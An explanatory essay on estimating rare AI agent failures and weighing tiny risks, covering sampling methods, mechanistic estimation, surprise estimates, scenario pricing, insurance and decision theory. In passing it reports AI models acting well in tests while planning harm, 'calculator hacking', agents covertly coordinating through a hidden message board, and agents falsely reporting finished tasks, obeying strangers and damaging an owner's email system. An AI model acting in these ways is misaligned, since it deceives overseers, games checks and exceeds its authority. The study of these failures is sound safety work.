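- One in ten of the prompts above 878 tokens exceeded 1,719.
- One in ten of the prompts above 1,719 tokens exceeded 8,118.
- About a third of the prompts above 8,118 tokens reached 20,000.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This estimate required 3,700 prompts. Testing that many random prompts directly would have produced about one such response, too few for a reliable estimate.

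Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates for all 12 models they tested, using only the models' responses. They stress that the results are not rates of failure in deployment. The prompts are strings of word fragments, unlike anything real users write, that a formula generates with the help of a second language model. Changing the second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the estimated probability of runaway output was 55% when one language model helped generate the prompts and 0.9% when another did. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, or for checking whether a repair has worked.

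The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and its average estimates fell within the expected range each time. They could make this comparison only where the behaviour was common enough to sample directly, so RareTrap's accuracy for much rarer events is unknown. The chain also needs a measure that rises gradually as a failure approaches. Response length is easy to measure, but progress towards deleting a customer database is harder, although developers might score steps such as finding the credentials and gaining permission to delete.

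### Estimating risk without finding a failing input

The methods so far depend on running the model and examining what it does. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, wants to use the model's internal calculations to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, even if no one can find an input that causes one.

Suppose a model acts catastrophically only when 20 internal features are strongly active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰, and nobody would ever observe one by testing. But if a shared cause activated all 20 features together, the probability could be as high as one in 100, so the estimate depends on the features being independent.

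The center's main concern is a model that deliberately behaves well in tests and plans to cause harm later. Such a model might pass every test people can devise. But it would probably misjudge its situation occasionally, so its probability of acting catastrophically would be higher than a harmless model's, even if both were tiny. A good enough estimate of that probability could reveal the difference.

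The proposal requires a "catastrophe detector" that can judge whether an action would cause great harm. The center suggests using a weaker, trusted AI with more time to examine each action, but admits that a more capable model might find harmful actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognising. The center also considers its simplest approach fundamentally flawed. That approach estimates the activity in one layer of the network at a time and discards information about how earlier layers calculated their results. If two layers perform the same complicated calculation and a third checks whether their results match, they always will, but this approach would estimate the probability of a match at 50%.

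*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested early versions of these ideas on very small language models. The researchers tried to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word when the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, and used about 4.3 billion runs to establish the true probabilities.

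The most accurate approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that are likely to produce the word, then corrects for having favoured them. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than normal, each success with that input counts as a thousandth of a success. The alternative closest to the center's proposal splits the model's internal activity into two parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real observations into billions of artificial ones. Both methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling.

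Importance sampling still fails if the search finds no input that works. Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that it often returned zero for the rarest words. They built a chain of conditional probabilities like RareTrap's, but used the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. Which method did better depended on how errors were weighted. When overestimates and underestimates mattered equally, the chain did better in two of the three models and about the same in the third. When underestimates mattered much more, the method that assumes independence could do better because it tended to overestimate, so a developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

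In 2025, the center adopted a more specific goal, which it explains in *Competing with sampling*. It aims to learn more about a network's outputs by studying its internal workings than it could by random sampling with the same amount of computation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for simple networks with random connections. Their method starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes their average, spread and departures from a bell curve, without ever running the network on an input. In some cases, it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations.

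The new method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. N samples reveal almost nothing about probabilities far below 1/N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of calculation, the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30% of the true value.

A network with random connections has not learned anything, and training creates the kinds of internal relationship that the method ignores. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record these relationships as they form during training and use them to correct the estimates. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. The team has also spent little time on how to describe real-world inputs mathematically. The results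 advance the theory, but developers cannot yet use them to estimate the risk from a working agent.

### What each method requires

| Method | Behaviour | Inputs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extending the highest scores** (Jones and colleagues) | Someone can measure its probability for each input | The test includes the risky kinds found in use, and the rarest scores follow a straight line | Word probabilities, or many repeated runs |
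| **Replaying conversations** (Williams and colleagues) | A grader can recognise it in a response | Future conversations resemble recent ones | The ability to run the model in a realistic copy of the product |
| **RareTrap** (Eshra and colleagues) | A score rises gradually as it approaches | An artificial source of prompts is acceptable | Prompts and responses only |
| **Importance sampling** (Wu and Hilton) | A precise rule can identify it | The normal probability of each input is known, and a search can find failing ones | Internal calculations that guide the search |
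| **Estimating from internal calculations** (Alignment Research Center) | A detector can express it as a calculation | A mathematical description of the inputs exists | The whole network, and probably a record of its training |

A developer with many user conversations could replay them to measure failures that occur at least once in several tens of thousands of responses, then extrapolate from the highest scores to estimate the danger from rarer inputs. Such estimates have been too low on real prompts, so the developer should add a safety margin and include unusual kinds of input in the test.

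All five methods need a behaviour that someone can specify or at least recognise, so discovering unknown kinds of failure requires other approaches. The replay comes closest to an exception, because an automated audit also searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that such an audit would have caught calculator hacking before its first appearance in GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common and visible within a single response. The message board that OpenAI's agents built would have been much harder to catch this way, because each note could look harmless to a grader who did not know that other agents were reading it.

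## How can anyone reason about outcomes nobody has imagined?

Nobody can estimate the probability of a particular outcome they have never thought of. But people can leave room for surprises in a forecast, measure how often surprises have occurred, and search for new ones by testing agents or writing scenarios. With these methods, they can learn much more about how likely the next surprise is than about how bad it could be.

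### Leaving room for "something else"

An analyst who divides all the probability among the outcomes on an incomplete list leaves none for the outcomes missing from it. The usual remedy is to add a catch-all entry for "something else".

The probability of an outcome nobody has imagined is hard to estimate, because an analyst cannot study how it would come about, count the opportunities for it or consult a specialist. People also tend to underestimate it. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people should have moved all of the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it.

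The severity of an unforeseen failure is even harder to estimate than its probability. Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% to 20% chance that its next serious agent failure will be of a kind it has not listed, and that the average loss from such a failure could be anywhere from $10,000 to $100 million. The loss estimates span a factor of 10,000 and the probabilities only a factor of four, so a better estimate of the probability would hardly narrow the expected loss. Losses from listed failures are a poor guide to losses from unlisted ones, since the company has probably built safeguards against the failures it listed.

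The company can still limit some losses without knowing what might cause them. If the payment system blocks an agent from paying out more than $5,000 a day, the agent cannot lose more than that a day in direct payments, whatever goes wrong with it.

### Revising probabilities when the list grows

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities and have a standard rule for revising them when someone learns that a listed possibility is true. As Steele and Stefánsson explain in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, the rule does not cover discovering that the list was incomplete. Philosophers call this discovery awareness growth.

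The economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for it. When a new possibility appears, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same:

P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

When someone discovers a new possibility, they can make room for it by lowering the probabilities of the old ones while keeping the ratios between them the same. Suppose an operator considers three mutually exclusive causes of an outage and gives a software bug a 50% probability, a permissions mistake 30% and an attack 20%. The operator then realises that two agents could have interfered with each other, and gives this a 10% probability. The old possibilities share the remaining 90% in the same 5:3:2 ratio, so they fall to 45%, 27% and 18%.

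The rule does not determine the 10%. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that it leaves the new probabilities partly undetermined, and they add an assumption to narrow them down. An operator who had already assigned some probability to a catch-all could take the 10% from that.

The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a broad version of the rule and applies it to two kinds of discovery. A weather forecaster may realise that a rainy day could be humid or dry, which splits an old possibility in two without changing its total probability. Or the forecaster may realise that the day could be misty instead of cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny. The probabilities of the old possibilities then all shrink by the same proportion to allow for mist.

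Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule works in the limited cases its supporters consider, but deny that rationality always requires it, because a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. For example, an investigator might think that a burst of odd agent activity is three times as likely to come from separate mistakes as from co-ordination. The investigator then realises that agents can leave notes for one another in a shared service. Co-ordination now looks easier, so keeping the ratio at three to one would be a mistake. Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to discoveries that give no reason to favour one old possibility over another.

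Even the restricted rule can fail, as Mahtani argues in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* with a pair of examples:

- **The flat:** You hear singing in the shower of a flat where you believe only Bob, a tenant, and his landlord live. You give each a 50% chance of being the singer, then realise that there may be another tenant. It seems natural to keep Bob and the landlord equal and let the total for tenants rise above 50%.
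- **The coin:** Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The chance of heads should stay at 50%, so the chance of a lion must fall below it.

The restricted rule gives the right answer for the flat, but for the coin it wrongly keeps heads and the lion equally likely, which pushes the probability of heads below 50%. The two examples have the same logical structure and differ only in what supports the original probabilities. You know the coin is fair whatever is on its tails side, but you based the even chances in the flat on your list of residents.

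The same difference matters for agents. A company that has measured an agent's overall failure rate over a million runs is like the person with the coin. If it recognises a new cause of failure, it should divide the rate it already knows among more causes. A company that estimated the rate by adding up every cause it could think of is like the guest in the flat, and should usually raise its estimate when it recognises a new cause.

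Philosophers and economists have not agreed on a replacement for the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's examples by splitting the problem into two stages, in which people first revise their picture of what is possible and then assign probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that someone who is even slightly unsure of their original probabilities may appear to break the rule, and proposes an extension that also lets people abandon those probabilities after a discovery. This seems sensible after a big surprise, which may mean the whole list of possibilities was badly made.

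### Measuring how often surprises occur

People cannot choose what they are unaware of, but Steele and Stefánsson observe in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that people do seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability of such a surprise. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

Chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of cases

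Suppose a company has logged 200 incidents involving its agents, and 30 kinds of incident have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 30 ÷ 200, or 15%. We can see why by removing each incident from the log in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the other 199. It will be missing in exactly 30 of the 200 cases.

If ten other kinds of incident have occurred exactly twice, a standard formula gives the estimate a 95% range of about 8% to 22%. The estimate also depends on incidents being independent and the mix of kinds staying the same. A new model or a new permission changes the mix, so the old log may be of little use for predicting surprises after the change.

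Counting incidents that share a cause separately can badly distort the estimate. Suppose 700 agents join in one attack of a kind nobody has seen before. If the company logs each agent separately, the total rises to 900 incidents and the estimate falls to 3.3%, as though surprises had become rarer. If it logs the attack once, the estimate stays at about 15%.

The estimate also depends on how finely the company categorizes incidents. If it uses ten broad categories and only one of them contains a single incident, the estimate is 0.5%. If it defines each category by the exact route to the failure, all 200 incidents may be unique, in which case the estimate is 100%. One reasonable approach is to put two incidents in the same category if the same safeguard would have stopped both, and to fix the categories before counting.

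The formula does not account for severity. If incidents of known and new kinds cost the same on average, new kinds account for 15% of the expected loss from the next incident. If known kinds cost an average of $10,000 and new kinds an average of $1 million, new kinds account for about 95%.

### Finding new failures by trial

Developers can also look for surprises before customers encounter them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a messaging service, file storage and the ability to run commands on isolated machines. Four agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

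The study describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, used up computing resources and passed unsafe practices to one another. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email. It disabled its own email program instead, after the researcher had twice approved that step, and did not properly check that the secret was gone. A risk assessor might well have listed "agent leaks a secret" and "agent deletes data", but would have been less likely to list "agent damages its owner's email system to protect a stranger's secret".

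Shapira and colleagues looked for "unknown unknowns" and did not try to measure failure rates. One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but the eleven cases cannot support a Good–Turing estimate because the researchers selected them as representative rather than at random.

The set-up probably made failures easier to produce. It didn't follow the software's security recommendations, which warn against letting several people use one agent, and some agents had administrator rights. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used their tools for working unprompted. The study is therefore better evidence of what people can get agents to do than of what agents do when left alone. Six agents that mostly waited for instructions were unlikely to build anything like the message board that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents used.

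### Imagining failures in advance

Some failures are too large or too dangerous to test for, so people have to imagine them. The international risk management standard ISO 31000 separates identifying risks from analysing their likelihood and consequences. This is particularly useful for agents, because a team that must attach a number to every idea may drop the ones it cannot quantify, which are the most likely to be new.

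One way to generate ideas is to assume that a failure has already happened and work out the cause, an exercise businesses call a premortem. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, does this for AI as a whole. He groups the possible causes into five families: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian countries, and a catch-all called the "hot mess".

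Comparing the families of risk shows where a remedy for one could worsen another. For example, restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies may reduce misuse but help a small group seize power.

Barak guesses that if AI does turn out badly, the most likely cause will be a "hot mess", in which many problems add up and no single event is to blame. Giving this catch-all category the most weight is candid, but it includes both outcomes nobody has imagined and combinations of outcomes people have already imagined. The combinations are easier to investigate, because a team that has listed ten hazards can go through all 45 pairs and ask whether the two hazards would be worse together than apart.

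### Dark speculation

Imagined failures do not come with probabilities or costs. Carpenter and colleagues propose a process called dark speculation, in which one group writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and another group prices them. Each round has these steps:

1. An agency writes a scenario that specifies the people, the AI systems, the actions and the order of events.
2. Insurance underwriters, the specialists who assess and price risks, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
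3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a total, publishes it with the scenario and starts again.

Each round moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The benefit is largest for scenarios that nobody would otherwise have considered. If an event happens λ times a year on average, costs ξ each time, and has a chance π of coming to an analyst's attention without the exercise, the analyst who skips the exercise will on average underestimate the annual loss by:

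(1 − π) × λ × ξ

An event that occurs once in 500 years and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If π is 30%, the average underestimate is $70 million a year.

This calculation assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Suppose they price the event at $100 million a year when the true figure is $10 million. Someone who relies on the exercise then overestimates the loss by $90 million. By the same formula, someone who skips it would put the loss at $30 million on average, overestimating by only $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that over-anxious pricing could make speculation worse than no speculation. They also warn that analysts who have imagined many disasters may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

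The process is modeled on an annual exercise in the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress created the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it splits the cost of extreme terrorist attacks between the federal government and insurers. Each year, the Treasury describes an attack that has never happened and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb spread radioactive material in Atlanta, and the description included the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

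*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government set up an exercise for AI similar to the Treasury's terrorism exercise for insurers. The essay describes the Treasury's 2026 scenario, in which a hijacked cargo plane destroys data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Lloyd's of London runs similar exercises, but with fewer participants. Its 2023 exercise involved 57 firms, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the Treasury's 2017 exercise.

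The essay concedes that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off others, while the Treasury's scenarios are mostly local. It argues that insurers can still reuse much of what they learn, because a cloud outage or an epidemic does similar damage whether or not AI caused it. This is a good argument about severity, but it helps less with probability, which depends heavily on the cause.

The Treasury's exercise has the same limitation. The Treasury asks insurers mainly for losses and does not ask how likely the attack is. The exercise's record is evidence that insurers can do the severity half of dark speculation every year at low cost, but not that they can estimate the frequency of unprecedented events.

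The program as a whole may also be a poor template for AI insurance. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that the program was not designed for cyber risk. Congress created it to restore terrorism cover that insurers had stopped selling. Insurers still sell cyber cover, but they worry that too many customers could claim at once. This objection applies more to the government's promise to share losses than to the scenario exercise, which could run without that promise.

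### When detail misleads

A detailed story often seems more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. In a study they described in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break accompanied by an invasion.

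This error is especially likely with long scenarios. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has an 11% chance of happening. The chance of a bomb at a particular street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, and nobody needs to know that figure.

Yet insurers need detailed scenarios to estimate losses. To calculate the damage from an attack on a city, for example, they need to know which buildings are affected and which way the wind is blowing. A sensible compromise is to use the detailed scenario to estimate losses, but to estimate the probability for the whole class of similar events, preferably before anyone has read the scenario. Scenario writers could help by marking which details are essential and which are only examples.

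Detail can also expose a weak step in a scenario. In *AI 2027*, a series of AI systems gradually become more capable and less trustworthy. Barak finds this more realistic than a scenario in a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability. *AI 2027* could still be improbable, even if it is the more realistic of the two.

Carpenter and colleagues rely mainly on keeping the writers and underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can assign a low frequency to a dramatic but implausible story. The August essay goes further and predicts that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears about AI. Separation should help because underwriters have no stake in the story, but they still read it and may find it as persuasive as anyone else would. The Treasury's exercise cannot show whether they would resist it, because they are not asked for probabilities.

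Scenario writers may favour events that resemble past ones or suit their own expertise, so Carpenter and colleagues also recommend using varied teams and auditing how the teams work. They want scenarios to include how people would probably respond, and they warn regulators against imposing the strictest rules just because someone has imagined a scenario in which the world ends.

Publishing scenarios also creates risks, because criminals could learn from them and a misaligned AI system could avoid the actions that people are prepared to detect. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder for other experts to find mistakes in them.

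### Checking whether the estimates are any good

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on the price of an imagined catastrophe unless it occurs. Every year, the Treasury compares its loss estimates with similar ones from the states, but agreement between estimators is weak evidence of accuracy if they share a blind spot. Some stronger checks are possible.

To test whether a list of scenarios is complete, its writers could seal it at the start of a year and later count how many of that year's serious incidents it covered. If it covered 12 of 20, they would have missed 40%. They would have to decide in advance what counts as a match. A scenario as vague as "agents cheat on tests" would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have helped anyone prevent it.

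Underwriters could test their loss estimates by estimating the cost of scenarios based on real but little-known incidents, without being told what the incidents cost. If they gave 90% ranges, about nine in ten of the true costs should fall inside them.

Checking probability estimates requires many scenarios. Suppose underwriters give each of 100 independent scenarios a 2% chance of occurring within a year. They should expect about two to occur. If none did, this would be weak evidence that the estimates were too high, because it would happen 13% of the time even if they were right. If ten occurred, the estimates would almost certainly be too low. This check works best for moderately serious events, and underwriters who estimate those well may still be poor judges of catastrophes.

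### How insurers treat losses from agents

An insurer that agrees to cover any loss an agent causes is covering failures nobody has listed as well as the listed ones, and many insurers would rather not do that. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes a withdrawal from AI risks and proposes four policies to build a stronger market. EconoFact, which publishes economic explainers, attributes insurers' caution about large losses partly to a lack of reliable data on AI incidents.

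Flaws shared by many agents are another reason for caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million because of an agent. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the cost will exceed $18 million in fewer than one year in 100. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the expected cost is still $10 million, but one year in 100 will cost $1 billion. An insurer that charged the same premium in both cases could go bankrupt in the second.

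AI developers themselves have trouble buying enough insurance. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. EconoFact notes that the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. These shortages are not direct evidence about the risks from agents, since developers also face large claims over matters such as copyright.

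A refusal to insure does not mean that a catastrophe is likely. An insurer may refuse because it cannot estimate the loss, or because the loss, however unlikely, would be too large to pay. Published figures for the worst case are rough. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage. AIUC puts the wider economic cost in the trillions if insurers then withdrew their cover. AIUC has a commercial interest in the subject, and the examples in the article are far smaller, such as a discount that Air Canada had to honour after its chatbot invented it.

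In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that the leading AI companies jointly fund their own insurer, which would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research. This would not spread the risk very widely, since a few companies with similar technology could be hit by the same flaw in the same year. The incident reviews might be more useful than the insurance. For example, OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May. If another company had heard about it then, it could have added hidden communication between agents to its own list of risks two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

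## How much weight should a tiny chance of disaster get?

Suppose a government can pay $10 million for a safeguard that removes a one-in-a-million chance of AI agents causing a $100 trillion loss, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. People who accept these figures may still disagree about whether to buy it if they weigh unlikely disasters by different rules.

| Rule | How it works | Most the government should pay |
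|---|---|---|
| **Expected value** | Multiply each loss by its probability | $100 million |
| **De minimis threshold of one in 100,000** | Ignore any outcome less likely than the threshold | Nothing |
| **Risk-weighted utility, for a cautious government** | Give the worst outcomes extra weight | About $200 million |
| **Maximin** | Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad | Almost $100 trillion |

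### Expected value and Pascal's mugging

One-millionth of $100 trillion is $100 million, so by expected value the safeguard is worth ten times its price. A common argument for using expected value is that it works best in the long run. Kosonen explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) that the average result of a long series of gambles is very likely to be close to the expected value. A government that faced 100 million independent risks like this one could expect about 100 disasters, and safeguards against all the risks would cost a tenth as much as those disasters.

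No government faces a series that long or could survive 100 such disasters. Kosonen also describes an argument that does not need a long run. If someone's choices break certain rules of consistency, a clever trader can lead them through a sequence of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. People who keep to those rules act as though they were maximizing expected utility, which replaces dollars with a measure of how much each outcome matters.

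The worst problem for expected value is fanaticism, the willingness to give up a sure benefit for an absurdly small chance of an enormous one. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a short dialogue in which an unarmed mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, so his expected gain is 100 happy days. The contents of the wallet are worth only one happy day, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more.

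One reply is that bigger promises deserve more disbelief. Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to pay him 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. This reasoning is sensible for a stranger's promise, but it may not hold for every gamble.

Another option is to cap how much any outcome can matter. Kosonen notes that the usual consistency rules require such a cap. But near the cap, saving a million more people counts for almost nothing.

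These puzzles don't arise for the $10 million safeguard, because the loss is limited and the probability is not absurdly small. By expected value, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of disaster is above one in 10 million. A more practical worry is that an estimate of one in a million could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten, partly because the model behind it may be wrong.

### A defence of fanaticism

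Many philosophers reject any theory that leads to fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that the alternatives are worse, and its argument doesn't assume that expected value is the right rule.

One of Wilkinson's arguments proceeds by small steps. *Puzzles for Some*, an online post, quotes a version of it from Tomi Francis. You have one year to live and can swap it for a ticket that gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years and a 0.1% chance of immediate death. With two tickets, you have a 99.9% × 99.9% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each extra ticket seems worth taking, yet with 10,000 tickets your chance of survival is about one in 22,000. To avoid this, you would have to refuse, at some point, a life ten times as long because it is very slightly less likely. Wilkinson concedes that some people will find this refusal easier to accept than fanaticism.

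A stranger argument for fanaticism relies on uncertainty about the past. Suppose you want the total amount of good in the world, past and future, to be as large as possible, but you refuse to give up a safe benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. You are also unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. If your uncertainty has a heavy enough tail, adding it to both options can make the risky one at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some of them. You should then prefer the risky option. But you know that if archaeologists told you exactly how life went there, you would return to the safe option whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and concludes that we should accept fanaticism instead.

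The argument relies on three principles:

- **Stochastic dominance:** If one option is at least as likely as another to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some, prefer it.
- **Negative reflection:** Don't prefer an option if you know you would stop preferring it whatever you learned.
- **Background independence:** Adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome should not change which option is better.

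Kosonen's thesis shows that the first two principles alone imply that fanaticism is false. The three together are therefore inconsistent, so they are a poor foundation for fanaticism. Kosonen concludes that any solution to these paradoxes requires giving up something that seems obviously rational. Beckstead and Thomas describe the choice in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* as between recklessness, which is close to fanaticism, and timidity, which means refusing trades like the later tickets.

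### Ignoring very small chances

A de minimis threshold is a probability below which a decision rule ignores an outcome. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the government ignores the one-in-a-million disaster and keeps its $10 million.

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who maximize expected utility will in some situations almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no benefit. We live only once, he says, and most of us will never make enough bets to win the enormous but improbable prizes. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for a person's own life than for the world as a whole, where countless people take risks and some of the unlikely gambles will succeed. But if a single disaster could affect everyone, there may be no other gambles left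 to make up for it.

Nobody has found a principled way to set the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing 51 tails in a row. The government should ignore the disaster under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's. Monton thinks people can reasonably choose different thresholds. Kosonen doubts that this works in ethics, where the question is which option is actually better.

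Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore small probabilities but don't have to. People have limited time and cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error. If they may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they may also ignore those with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson objects that the same reasoning would justify a slightly larger margin, then one larger still, until people could ignore everything. In the version Smith prefers, the threshold can vary between decisions. When a decision has finitely many possible outcomes, people can set the threshold below the probability of the least likely one, which would keep the $100 trillion disaster in the calculation.

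Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that our evidence is often too coarse to establish a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that this can sometimes justify rounding the probability down to zero. This is a good answer to Pascal's mugger. It is less convincing for a risk from AI agents if the same coarse evidence is compatible with probabilities of both one in a million and one in 1,000, because rounding down then means choosing the most comfortable estimate.

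Ignoring small risks also leads to odd choices. A government that treated the risk as zero would have no reason to accept the safeguard even if it were free. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that people who exclude a possibility will not take any bet on it, so they would refuse to pay a penny for insurance that covered the whole loss. One remedy is to use the ignored outcomes as tiebreakers, but Kosonen shows that this fails in more complicated cases.

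Intuition is also an unreliable guide here. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people ignore even a 1% risk, their comfort in ignoring a one-in-a-million risk is weak evidence that they should ignore it.

### A thousand small risks

Suppose the government learns of 1,000 separate scenarios, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 trillion loss, and each with its own $10 million safeguard.

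- Chance of each scenario: 1 in 1,000,000, or a tenth of the threshold
- Chance of at least one: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000 ≈ 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the threshold

Officials will ignore every scenario if they examine them one by one, but if they group the same scenarios into a single risk called "disaster caused by AI agents", they will find it well above the threshold, even though the actual danger hasn't changed. Buying every safeguard would cost $10 billion and remove an expected loss of about $100 billion.

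Someone who wants to dismiss a risk can always divide it into events that are each very improbable. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen gives the example of a catastrophic pandemic that begins between 1 and 2 p.m. on January 4, 2055. The probability is tiny for that hour and for every other hour, even if the risk over the century is high.

An obvious fix is to group outcomes by how bad they are, so that all the $100 trillion losses count as one outcome. This works for the 1,000 scenarios if their losses are exactly equal, but if the losses differ even slightly, each scenario becomes a separate outcome again and officials would ignore them all.

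Kosonen considers a better version, called tail discounting, which ranks all outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, up to the threshold. In the example, the government would ignore the worst one-in-100,000 slice and count the rest of the one-in-1,000 risk. It would buy 990 safeguards and stop, because the last ten scenarios would together have a probability no higher than the threshold. The value of each safeguard would therefore depend on how many others the government had already bought.

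A trader could also exploit people who follow tail discounting, because they will sometimes pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatical ones or to circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Thresholds may still be useful for deciding what to investigate first. But a regulator that uses one should add up similar risks before applying it, or companies could get any danger below the threshold by splitting it into enough specific scenarios.

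### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a rule that takes into account how an option's outcomes are spread as well as their average. When there are only two possible outcomes, the value of an option is:

value of the worse outcome + r(p) × (value of the better outcome − value of the worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², it gives more weight to the worse outcome, as a cautious person would, which is like trying each option twice and judging it by the worse result.

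Without the safeguard, the chance of avoiding the disaster is 0.999999. Squaring this gives about 0.999998, so the disaster gets a weight of two in a million instead of one. If the cautious government counts every dollar equally, it should pay up to $200 million for the safeguard. But Buchak's theory also allows people to favour risk. With r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)², the disaster gets a weight of one in a trillion, and the government should pay no more than $100.

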